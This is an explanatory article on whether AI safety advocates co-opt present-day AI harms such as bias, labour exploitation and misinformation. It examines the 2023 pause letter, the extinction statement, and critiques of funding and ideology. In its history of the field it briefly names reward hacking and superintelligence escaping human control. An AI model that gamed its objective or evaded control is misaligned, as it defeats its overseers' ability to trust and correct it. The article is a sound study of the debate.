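# The charge that AI safety advocates co-opt present-day harms

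## What is the charge that AI safety advocates co-opt present-day harms?

Some scholars in AI ethics accuse AI safety advocates of co-opting present-day harms. They say the advocates cite bias, labour exploitation and misinformation to gain standing for their own cause, but do little about these problems. Safety advocates are the people and organisations that argue publicly for policies to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They belong to the AI safety community, which is mainly concerned with severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. The AI ethics community studies the harms of systems already in use, such as discrimination, the exploitation of workers and decisions for which nobody is accountable. Both communities include researchers and campaigners who object to the unchecked spread of AI.

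### The two communities

AI safety began as philosophy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could turn out so well or so badly that researchers must learn to align it with human aims before anyone builds it. Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence built by current methods will escape control and end human life. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into an engineering agenda of five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good, treated reducing existential risk as a moral priority. The term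 now usually means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Émile Torres, a hostile critic of the field, writes in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) that Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 for anything that would prevent a vast posthuman utopia, so that never building superintelligence would itself count as a catastrophe.

The AI safety community grew up largely outside universities. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes four channels through which its ideas spread: online community-building (career advice and web forums), forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that the community has no peer-reviewed conference devoted to it alone, and much of its newest work appears as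 preprints and blog posts. The rest is submitted to general machine-learning conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, found that safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics research during that period.

AI ethics has older academic roots, in technology ethics and in the sociology of science and technology. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), it gained momentum when systems in everyday use began to cause visible, documented damage. Its two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both date from 2018. Its researchers study biased decisions, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and AI's energy use. When a system misbehaves,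 a safety researcher tends to suspect a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose interests the objective served.

The standard example of bias is American health-care software that picked out patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it passed over Black patients who were as sick as the white patients it selected, because it chose patients by their predicted cost and the health system spent less on Black patients with the same illnesses. On labour, *Time* reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers earned less than two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter for toxic text. Finished products can exploit workers too. The paper *AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of software that sets unsustainably low wages for gig workers because the platform has tuned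 it for profit. In an example of misinformation, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call two days before the state's presidential primary in January 2024, in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them to save their vote for November.

The line between the AI ethics and AI safety communities is blurry. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who mostly sympathizes with AI safety, calls the difference "mostly one of emphasis". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, also wants to drop the labels "near-term" and "long-term", because many in the field now expect dangerous systems within years.

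### The four parts of the charge

The charge consists of four claims: safety advocates cite present-day harms, they do so to gain standing, they do little about those harms, and this wrongs the people whose work or suffering they cite. One claim could be true while others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Readers can check whether advocates cite present-day harms by looking at their open letters, campaign pages, testimony and fundraising appeals, but not every mention supports the charge. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, told *Rolling Stone* that the replacement of humans by a superior digital intelligence is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though he said these are happening now and need urgent attention. He ranks these harms below his own worry, which is unlikely to win him credit with the people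 who suffer them. Stronger evidence would be a text in which an advocate offers bias or exploitation as a reason to adopt a policy she wants in order to prevent extinction.

Motive is harder to establish. A public text can't establish it, but strategy documents could, if a planning memo, a brief to a funder or the results of message-testing showed that a group chose to talk about discrimination to gain access. Without such documents, a critic must infer the motive from conduct that also has innocent explanations. An advocate may care about both kinds of harm, believe that weak oversight causes both, or want an alliance and say so openly. Her history helps to distinguish these explanations from a strategic motive. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) applies this test to a different accusation, that AI executives warn of extinction to enrich their companies.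 He points out that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was already debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology. By the same reasoning, an advocate who wrote about discriminatory software years before she needed allies is less likely to have taken up the subject for strategic reasons than one who first raised it in the month her campaign launched.

Budgets, staff time, research output and lobbying records are evidence of whether advocates do little about the harms. But a charity with four employees can do little about any harm, so a fairer measure compares the prominence an organisation gives a harm in its campaign with the share of its effort that goes to reducing it. By this measure, a group that opens every speech with misinformation should devote a larger share of its effort to reducing misinformation than one that mentions it in passing. An advocate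 whose accounts show no spending on discrimination may still have done something about it by helping to pass a law that requires independent audits of AI systems, since those audits might catch a discriminatory hiring tool as well as a dangerous model.

Showing that co-option wrongs anyone takes argument, because no document can establish it. Those who may have a grievance include the audience, if the campaign has misled them about its purpose; the researchers, if advocates have used their findings in a way they reject; and the patients or data labellers whose bad experiences advocates have used to introduce their own case. Advocates can reply that anyone may cite published research, and that a patient whom an algorithm passed over may not much mind who publicises the fact.

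The full charge requires all four elements. An advocate who sincerely deplores bias but devotes no resources to it is at worst inconsistent. One who brings up bias for tactical reasons and works hard to reduce it is doing ordinary coalition politics.

### Three charges that resemble it

The most common complaint against AI safety, the distraction charge, is that talk of extinction draws attention or money away from present-day harms. Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist and lead author of a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, makes this charge in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*. She worries about "where the spotlight isn't", and notes that few people in the technology industry need to fear that a biased algorithm will refuse them a job, a loan or parole. The charge is about effects, so it could hold even against an advocate with good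 motives.

The charge of distraction is also in tension with the charge of co-option. Critics who allege distraction usually object that safety advocates leave out present-day harms, while those who allege co-option object that advocates include them. The extinction statement, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It did not mention bias, exploited workers or misinformation, so its signatories could not have co-opted those harms in it, but it helped set off a surge of complaints about distraction. An advocate who responds to such complaints by adding a paragraph on bias to her next speech can then be accused of co-option. A critic can make both charges without contradiction, but only by asking for more than words, such as money, staff, or a place for the present-day harm in the bill the advocate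 is lobbying for.

Other critics see a company plot. Alexander distinguishes three versions, in which executives talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to divert newspapers from nearer harms, or to win rules that shut out competitors. Richard Seymour combines the first two in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), where he argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their work deserves unprecedented investment. Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the whole story of extinction. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the industry, said in October 2026 that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". She argues in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that company leaders market their systems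 as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves in order to escape liability under existing law. In the version Alexander attacks, by contrast, the companies want strict rules that only they can meet.

Alexander's main reply is that independent experts are as worried as company staff. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the fear is a marketing device, but it is less relevant to Gebru's point, since executives could sincerely fear extinction and still lobby for lenient treatment. It has no bearing on the charge of co-option, because people who make that charge, unlike those who allege hype, generally accept that safety advocates believe in the risk of extinction but doubt that they care about bias.

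The third neighbouring complaint is about the word "safety". Silva and Oduro argue that companies, government institutes and research nonprofits have defined it around weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and have treated racism as a lesser matter that belongs to "ethics". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) applies a distinction from philosophy between the meaning people believe they give a term and the meaning that governs how they use it. Safety researchers may offer a definition broad enough to include work on algorithmic bias and misinformation, but in practice they don't class that work as safety. Funding can also depend on what counts as safety. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems.

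People on the other side have the opposite complaint. The main article in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* warns against stretching the term to cover issues such as the ethnic diversity of generated images, arguing that this drags the prevention of nuclear or biological disaster into toxic politics. Alondra Nelson, one of the two scholars who noted the cuts, replies there that academic researchers first identified the problem of safe algorithmic systems, and that some people now want to narrow the term. Whoever is right, this dispute is about who gets left out of a category, whereas co-option means bringing a harm in and then neglecting it.

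An invented example shows the differences. Suppose a campaign group, Brake, hands out a card that reads: "AI has already denied care to sick Black patients and faked a president's voice to keep voters at home. Next it could end human life. Tell your representative to ban the training of larger models." An internal memo advises staff to lead with discrimination because it tests well with people who find extinction far-fetched, and the group spends all its money on lobbying for the ban. Brake has cited present-day harms to gain standing and done little about them, so the only open question is whether that is wrong. The distraction charge looks weak, since half the card is about present-day harms and some passers-by may be hearing of them for the first time. There is no company plot, because Brake takes no money from the industry and wants to stop its main line of work. Nor has Brake taken over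 the word "safety", which isn't on the card.

Small changes to the case would change the criticism. If Brake deleted the card's opening sentence, nobody could accuse it of co-option, but a critic might ask why the card doesn't mention the patients. If an AI company printed the card instead, and replaced the ban with a licence that only it could obtain, it would be reasonable to suspect a plot. If Brake added that safety means preventing extinction and the rest is ethics, Silva and Oduro's complaint would apply. The memo and the accounts matter just as much, because a critic who has only the card can show only that Brake cites the harms.

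### How often critics make the charge in print

Critics in print commonly accuse AI safety advocates of distracting from present-day harms but rarely of co-opting them. Roytburg and Miller name two arguments that keep the safety and ethics communities from collaborating, and neither is co-option. One is distraction, and the other is that the recommendations of AI ethics are too vague for engineers to use. Häggström treats competition for attention as the main source of conflict, and cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. The pattern held in the autumn of 2026, when, besides Seymour, Lennard (2026) put the distraction charge in her headline, *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. These examples are a sample and not a count, but they lean heavily toward distraction. The obvious test case for co-option is the pause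 letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month halt in training models stronger than GPT-4 and cited research from AI ethics.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who sorted 3,555 papers by how each field treats the other, give one of the clearest published versions of the charge. They warn that when the two communities share conferences and committees but talk past each other, this can allow "superficial co-optation", in which people cite the other side's worries "as rhetorical cover" and carry on with much the same research, aims and policies as before. This describes the citing, the motive and the inaction, though "cover" suggests protection from criticism more than an attempt to gain credibility. They do not claim that anyone is wronged. They also describe a possibility and accuse nobody by name, and their warning applies to both communities. It would equally fit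 an ethics researcher who added a line about catastrophic risk to a grant application but changed nothing in the project.

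## What happened when the 2023 pause letter cited AI ethics research?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, released the pause letter on 28 March 2023, though it is dated 22 March. By that Friday, more than 1,800 people had signed it, including Elon Musk. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that four researchers whose work the Institute had cited were by then objecting publicly.

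### What the letter contains

The dispute began with the first sentence of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which states that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". It adds that extensive research has shown this and that the top AI labs acknowledge it. A footnote cites twelve works in support, in alphabetical order. Most are standard reading in AI safety, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0* by Max Tegmark, the physicist who is the Institute's president. The others include a study of language models and the labour market and a survey of ethical and social risks by researchers at DeepMind. The first entry is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender with Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

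Bender and her co-authors argued that large language models string together likely words without understanding them, that building ever larger models uses a great deal of energy, and that the models pick up prejudices from the web text they are trained on. They warned that because the output reads as if a person wrote it, people will believe it when it is false and absorb its prejudices.

The four questions that follow in the letter are whether we should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of civilization.

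The Institute's main request was the six-month halt, which it wanted governments to impose if the labs would not stop voluntarily. During the halt, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The Institute also wanted new regulators, oversight of large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media, audits and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes. It asked for public money for technical safety research and for institutions that could cope with economic and political upheaval.

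### How the cited researchers reacted

Mitchell had led ethical AI research at Google and had since moved to the AI company Hugging Face. She told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas as given and put forward "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of" the Institute. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Her second remark is the distraction charge. The first, about who benefits, is closer to the co-option charge, though she did not accuse the Institute of feigning any concern.

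Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had a different complaint. The Institute had cited a paper in which she and a co-author argued that AI already in use could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions about them. She disputed the link between these risks and human-competitive machines: "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks."

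She also found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about propaganda. Campaigners had documented a rise in misinformation on Twitter after he bought it, and she said the company's planned charges for research data were already hampering her lab's work on the subject. Of that week's complaints, this one comes closest to the full charge of co-option, because she was accusing someone of publicly voicing concern about a harm while making it worse. But it concerns only one signatory. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Institute, though Tegmark said Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

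Bender went through the letter on Twitter almost paragraph by paragraph. She welcomed the question about propaganda, and she supported watermarks and liability so long as the liability falls on people and companies. She rejected the use of her paper. She pointed out that it was about large language models and that its authors had worried about concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the supply of information and the natural environment, never about systems being too powerful.

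On 31 March the paper's four authors replied in a joint statement through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with a number of the letter's requests and noted that they had proposed some of them, such as watermarks, in the paper it cited. But they found these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They blamed the letter's emphasis on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to a footnote that listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially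 catastrophic" effects, as if it had not already ruined lives.

Part of this criticism is unfair to the letter. Its question about propaganda and its request for watermarks both concern synthetic media, and the Institute wrote that unelected tech leaders must not make these decisions alone, a line the four authors endorsed in the same statement. But the four were right about exploited workers. The summary on DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators to prevent "exploitative labor practices", and the letter makes no such request.

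Not every cited author objected. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Reuters that he stood by the letter and that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

Tegmark answered the others by telling Reuters, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." He said it did not mean that they endorsed the letter or that the Institute endorsed everything they thought. This is a reasonable rule that most scholars follow, and it makes the dispute easy to test by checking whether "Stochastic Parrots" supports the letter's first sentence.

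"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" supports half of the letter's claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose "profound risks to society". It warns, in a passage quoted by Willison (2023), that "applications that aim to believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms", which is close to the letter's claim about risk. But it also argues that large language models imitate human writing without understanding it, and that people come to harm when they mistake the imitation for a mind. The Institute believed that systems such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, were becoming human-competitive at general tasks, so it treated a paper on the dangers of large language models as evidence about the dangers of human-competitive systems. It therefore cited the paper in support of a description the paper argues against. Had the letter said only that large language models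 can pose serious risks to society, Bender would have had little reason to object to the footnote, but the sentence would have led less directly to the letter's concern about loss of control.

### The letter and the four parts of the charge

The Institute's letter cited present-day harms, but fewer than the controversy might suggest. It raises misinformation, but on labour it covers only job losses, not the exploitation of data labellers. It does not mention bias or discrimination, even though the first paper in its footnote is largely about them.

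The Future of Life Institute addressed present harms soon after publishing the letter. On 31 March, its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether the group was unconcerned about such harms, followed by a list that begins with discrimination and bias. The FAQs also thanked the scholars who bring these harms to light, and mentioned the Institute's support for the European Union's AI Act and for US action against misleading claims about AI. Twelve days later, the Institute published a brief for lawmakers, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). Its introduction opens with misinformation, moves on to "entrenched discrimination and biases", and mentions the threat to human existence only at the end of its second paragraph.

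| Harm | Pause letter (dated 22 March) | FAQ (31 March) | Introduction to the policy brief (12 April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | In a question about propaganda | Yes | Yes, before any other harm |
| Bias | No | Yes | Yes, immediately after misinformation |
| Exploited workers | No, only job loss | Only "adverse impact on labor" | No, only unstable labour markets |

A critic who suspects the Institute's motives could point to the order of events. Bias was missing from the letter, appeared in the FAQ three days after the release, while the complaints were coming in, and came first by the time the Institute was addressing legislators. This is consistent with the Institute having learned which harms get attention, but also with it regretting an omission that critics had pointed out, and the public texts don't show which explanation is right. The research footnote is less damning than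 it sounds, because although it was certainly there to lend authority to the opening claim, every citation serves that purpose.

The signatories' motives are better documented than the drafters'. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and environmental damage, and the summary in Communications of the ACM adds the abusive conditions in which people label training data. This is a small group that chose to respond, but present-day concerns were the reason many of them signed, so it is hard to treat those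 concerns as included only for show.

The survey provides less evidence about the Institute. According to the FAQ, the Institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. A critic could even use the survey to argue that worries about misinformation attracted signatories who made a letter about losing control of civilization look respectable. The survey can't confirm this, because people who already feared misinformation might have signed a letter that never mentioned it.

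The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that the letter offered nothing to reduce the harms it named. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they agreed that misinformation, labour and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but complained that in each case the letter described a speculative harm and ignored one that was already hurting people. On misinformation, the letter focused on propaganda campaigns, while they worried about careless use, such as the 77 financial articles that the news site CNET drafted with an automated tool, 41 of which contained errors. On labour, the letter focused on the end of all jobs, while they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without paying and to the badly paid workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT. They also noted that a pause on new models does nothing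 about the harms of models already in use.

Their last point is correct about the pause but too sweeping about the letter. Watermarks would help a voter who hears a faked voice, and a good audit might catch a biased lending system. The April brief recommends certification by outside auditors and gives a credit-scoring system that discriminates against ethnic groups as an example of what to look for. Their division between speculative and real harms has also held up only in part. The cloned Biden call reached New Hampshire voters ten months after they wrote, and it was deliberate deception, though it used a voice clone and not a language model. Their criticism is fully correct about exploited workers. Nothing the Institute asked for in the letter would have raised data labellers' pay or let them refuse the worst material.

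The data labellers could complain that the letter neglected them, but not that it used them, since the Institute never mentioned them. The four authors have a stronger case that the letter wronged them, because readers who trusted the footnote would have believed that Gebru and Bender had found evidence of danger from human-competitive machines. The authors corrected this within days and many news outlets carried the correction, so the harm to their reputations was probably slight, but they had to spend time disowning a position they had never held.

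### The extinction statement

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, which placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement had no footnotes and no list of harms. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Hinton and Bengio all signed it.

Critics could not accuse the statement on extinction risk of misusing their research, but Bender called it a diversion. She compared the industry's alarm to the villains of *Scooby-Doo*, who dress up as monsters to keep people away from what they are doing. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes her list of the practices being hidden: data theft, wasteful use of energy, the scaling up of biases and the pollution of the information ecosystem. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI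 Really an Urgent Priority?*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai and Narayanan (2023), argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They guessed that most of the signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off, whereas existing systems were already doing concentrated harm. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan added that if the signatories really believed current systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the executives among them ought to shut down their data centres at once.

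Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, argued that the Center for AI Safety's statement lent credibility to extinction from AI by listing it alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Her objection resembles the co-option charge because it accuses the Center of using other causes to gain credibility, but neither of those causes is a harm from AI. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories also included professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology, whereas the pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" without asking its authors. The professors' consent doesn't answer Luccioni's objection, however, because she was concerned with the effect on the public. Whether the comparison misleads anyone depends on how likely extinction from AI is, and if the signatories are right about that, the comparison is accurate.

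The Center for AI Safety had not ignored present-day harms altogether. The press release calls it crucial to address the damage that people around the world already feel, and in it Hendrycks names misinformation among the immediate risks. In the following week the Center endorsed several proposals that came out of work on current systems. Its *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* backs calls by the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI, for developers of general-purpose models to be held legally liable and for regulators to scrutinise how companies build those models. It also supports the human oversight that the draft EU act required for high-risk systems. The document gives a reason for each proposal, arguing, for instance, that liability could help redress bias and misinformation while making companies take safety more seriously. A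 one-page endorsement takes little effort, but a newsletter from the Center openly stated its aim, which was to build a broad coalition.

### Faults in naming the harms and in leaving them out

Safety advocates drew criticism both in March, when they named some present-day harms, and in May, when they named none. They might reasonably ask what wording their critics would have accepted.

Two of the critics, Narayanan and Bender, responded to both the March letter and the May statement, and their responses were consistent. In March Narayanan wanted the Institute to deal with misinformation and labour in the forms they already took, and in May he wanted the signatories to give those same harms more weight than extinction. Bender praised the letter's question about propaganda but attacked its talk of digital minds, and in May she attacked a statement that consisted of little else. Neither ever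 told safety advocates to keep quiet about present-day harms. The complaint about the footnote is separate. An author may consistently want people to discuss bias and not want her paper on bias cited in support of a claim about something else.

Lazar's case is more interesting because he had signed the pause letter, as Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* records. He could consistently sign the letter and reject the statement. The letter included requests for audits, liability and regulators, which a person chiefly worried about present-day harms could want, while the statement contained only a ranking that he rejected.

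In June 2023, more than 150 people, including Gebru and Nelson, signed a statement from the FAccT conference that set out the ethics community's own priorities. The statement, reprinted in VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, begins with harms that FAccT researchers had documented, including biased algorithms that deny people life-saving health care, and calls on policymakers to use existing tools. It doesn't mention extinction. When Nelson shared it, she wrote that both present harms and uncertain future ones deserve urgent attention.

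The Institute could have addressed some of these criticisms by editing the letter to describe "Stochastic Parrots" accurately, name the data labellers and add a request about their pay. But Lazar and colleagues wanted present-day risks to come first, and someone who believes AI may soon kill everyone can't agree to that without changing her mind about the danger.

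## What grounds do the critics give?

Researchers who want present-day harms to come first object to AI safety on several grounds. They say that policymakers listen to the wrong research, that the extinction debate overlooks the people AI already hurts, that a few rich donors turned AI safety into a field, and that longtermism gives people alive today almost no weight. Most of these objections support the distraction charge. Some also bear on co-option, because they would explain why a safety advocate might cite a harm she has no plan to reduce.

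### Whose research counts

The critics say little about who deserves credit, though AI ethics researchers had studied biased software for years before the pause letter. Even Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" mentioned credit only in passing when they answered the letter.

Alex Hanna, the director of research at DAIR, and Bender care more about whose research policymakers trust than about who gets credit. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they urge policymakers to rely on peer-reviewed scholarship about the harms of AI. They dismiss much of what the companies publish as "junk science", saying that nobody can reproduce it and that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. Their main examples concern GPT-4. Microsoft researchers wrote a 155-page paper claiming to find "sparks" of general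 intelligence in it, and OpenAI reported that it could solve problems absent from its training data but refused to let anyone see that data. Hanna and Bender complain that "AI doomers" then cite such papers as evidence that machines might go rogue.

The critics were right that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's claim. They also wrote that language models cannot reason and that anyone who thinks otherwise is acting on faith, but this part of their case has not lasted. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and no training data contained those proofs. The demand for research that outsiders can check is still reasonable, and safety advocates who want the public to believe their warnings have as much reason as anyone to make it.

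Neither writer has softened their criticism. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (May 2026) mocked Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" with Tegmark among the speakers. Sanders built his career on wages and inequality, so campaigners against exploitative data work might have hoped for his help.

### Who gets hurt

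The harms Hanna and Bender list include wrongful arrests, management software that cheats workers of their wages, and hate speech in languages other than English. They also describe employers who lay people off and then rehire them at lower pay to correct the output of the system that replaced them. Most of the people harmed in these ways have little money or political influence.

Gebru thinks the fear of extinction reflects the comfortable lives of those who promote it. She recalls that when she asked Musk in 2015 why he didn't regard climate change as the existential risk, he answered that it would not kill every human, whereas AI could. She told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that billionaires worry about extinction because they are too privileged to think of anything else that might attack them.

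*Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* reproduces part of an interview with Whittaker, known for leading the messaging app Signal. She says that low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate disaster already live with threats to their existence, and that AI makes some of those threats worse. She argues that waiting for a danger that also threatens the richest implies that the existing threats "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world".

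Extinction would kill a data labeller in Nairobi as surely as a billionaire, and the labeller would have gained less from the technology beforehand. Whittaker's objection is about timing. She says influential people became alarmed only when the danger reached them. It is fair to ask whether this is true of a particular person, and the answer will differ from one to the next.

Her argument also suggests a possible objection to citing a present-day harm in a speech about extinction. A speaker who mentions a wrongful arrest only to show how bad things might get for everybody uses the arrested man's trouble as a warning to others, when he might prefer her help in getting the police to stop using the software.

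### Whose money built the field

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imaginary undergraduate who wants to think about the ethics of AI. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the web forums, takes a job building language models, and then realises that the community that steered her there also increasingly shapes what journalists and politicians think about AI. Ahmed and her co-authors attribute part of the community's rise to Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, who committed large sums to longtermist causes in 2022 through his FTX Future Fund. The fund paid for organisations, research and media projects. It dissolved when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt that year, but the community it had helped to enlarge survived.

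*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights the study's more worrying findings: the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, a fairly small group has outsized influence on policy, and people in such a close network may come to think alike. As a remedy, it proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge the results.

Ahmed and her co-authors chose not to study the AI ethics community in depth, so their work can't show whether money for safety came at the expense of ethics. It does show why outsiders who hear the same message from a nonprofit, a forecaster and a company researcher might mistake it for three independent opinions.

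The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is still recruiting through a team whose job is to increase the supply of talent for preventing global catastrophes, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, written by one of its employees. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) discuss the grant-maker's earlier recruitment in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. They report that Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed a fellow, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. The three authors say this demonstrates a direct channel of influence. The placement shows access, but to show influence they would need evidence that Heinrich took positions he would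 not otherwise have taken.

Gebru attacked effective altruism's role in AI in *Wired* in 2022. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she says that the people who fear superintelligence are in effect preventing her from doing her job. For years she could ignore them, she explains, because they were on the fringe and many in the field laughed at them, but then they became leading funders of the companies that dominate AI. She cites Anthropic, which she says received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expects Anthropic's sale of shares to send billions of dollars back to the movement.

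The critics' point about billionaire funding is better understood as one about power, since whoever pays for the fellowships and the research has a large say in which dangers politicians hear about. The funding doesn't make a prediction less likely to be true. But that power would make co-option, where it occurs, more objectionable. A rich movement that gets its most persuasive examples from a poorer one could afford to give something in return.

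Some critics go further and treat the talk of extinction as a company plot. Gebru told Duran that AI leaders send a coded message that "the good guys" will bring utopia if they control the machine and anyone else will bring the apocalypse. She said they were amplifying this message in 2026 with share sales and defence contracts in view. Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to discuss, because either AI stays under control and profits are safe, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. Alexander thinks such a plot would be "incredibly dumb" and points to insiders who gave up money to raise the alarm, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise it. By contrast, Yann LeCun, the only one of the three most famous deep learning pioneers who says he isn't worried, runs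 a $3 billion AI company. Gebru could reply that a person may sincerely fear superintelligence and also believe that he is the right man to build it. Alexander has a partial answer to this, since an adviser whom Amodei hired at OpenAI in 2017 proposed that rival laboratories form a coalition and coordinate with an international body like NATO.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres trace the money and the fear of extinction to a set of ideologies they named TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the Truthdig discussion, Torres explains that transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings radically, and that extropianism was their first organised movement, in the early 1990s. Singularitarians expect a machine that improves itself until it far surpasses us. Modern cosmists hope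 to colonise space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists try to train themselves to think better, which would help clever people bring about such a future. Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle, and longtermism the part that joins its themes into one view of what the future should be.

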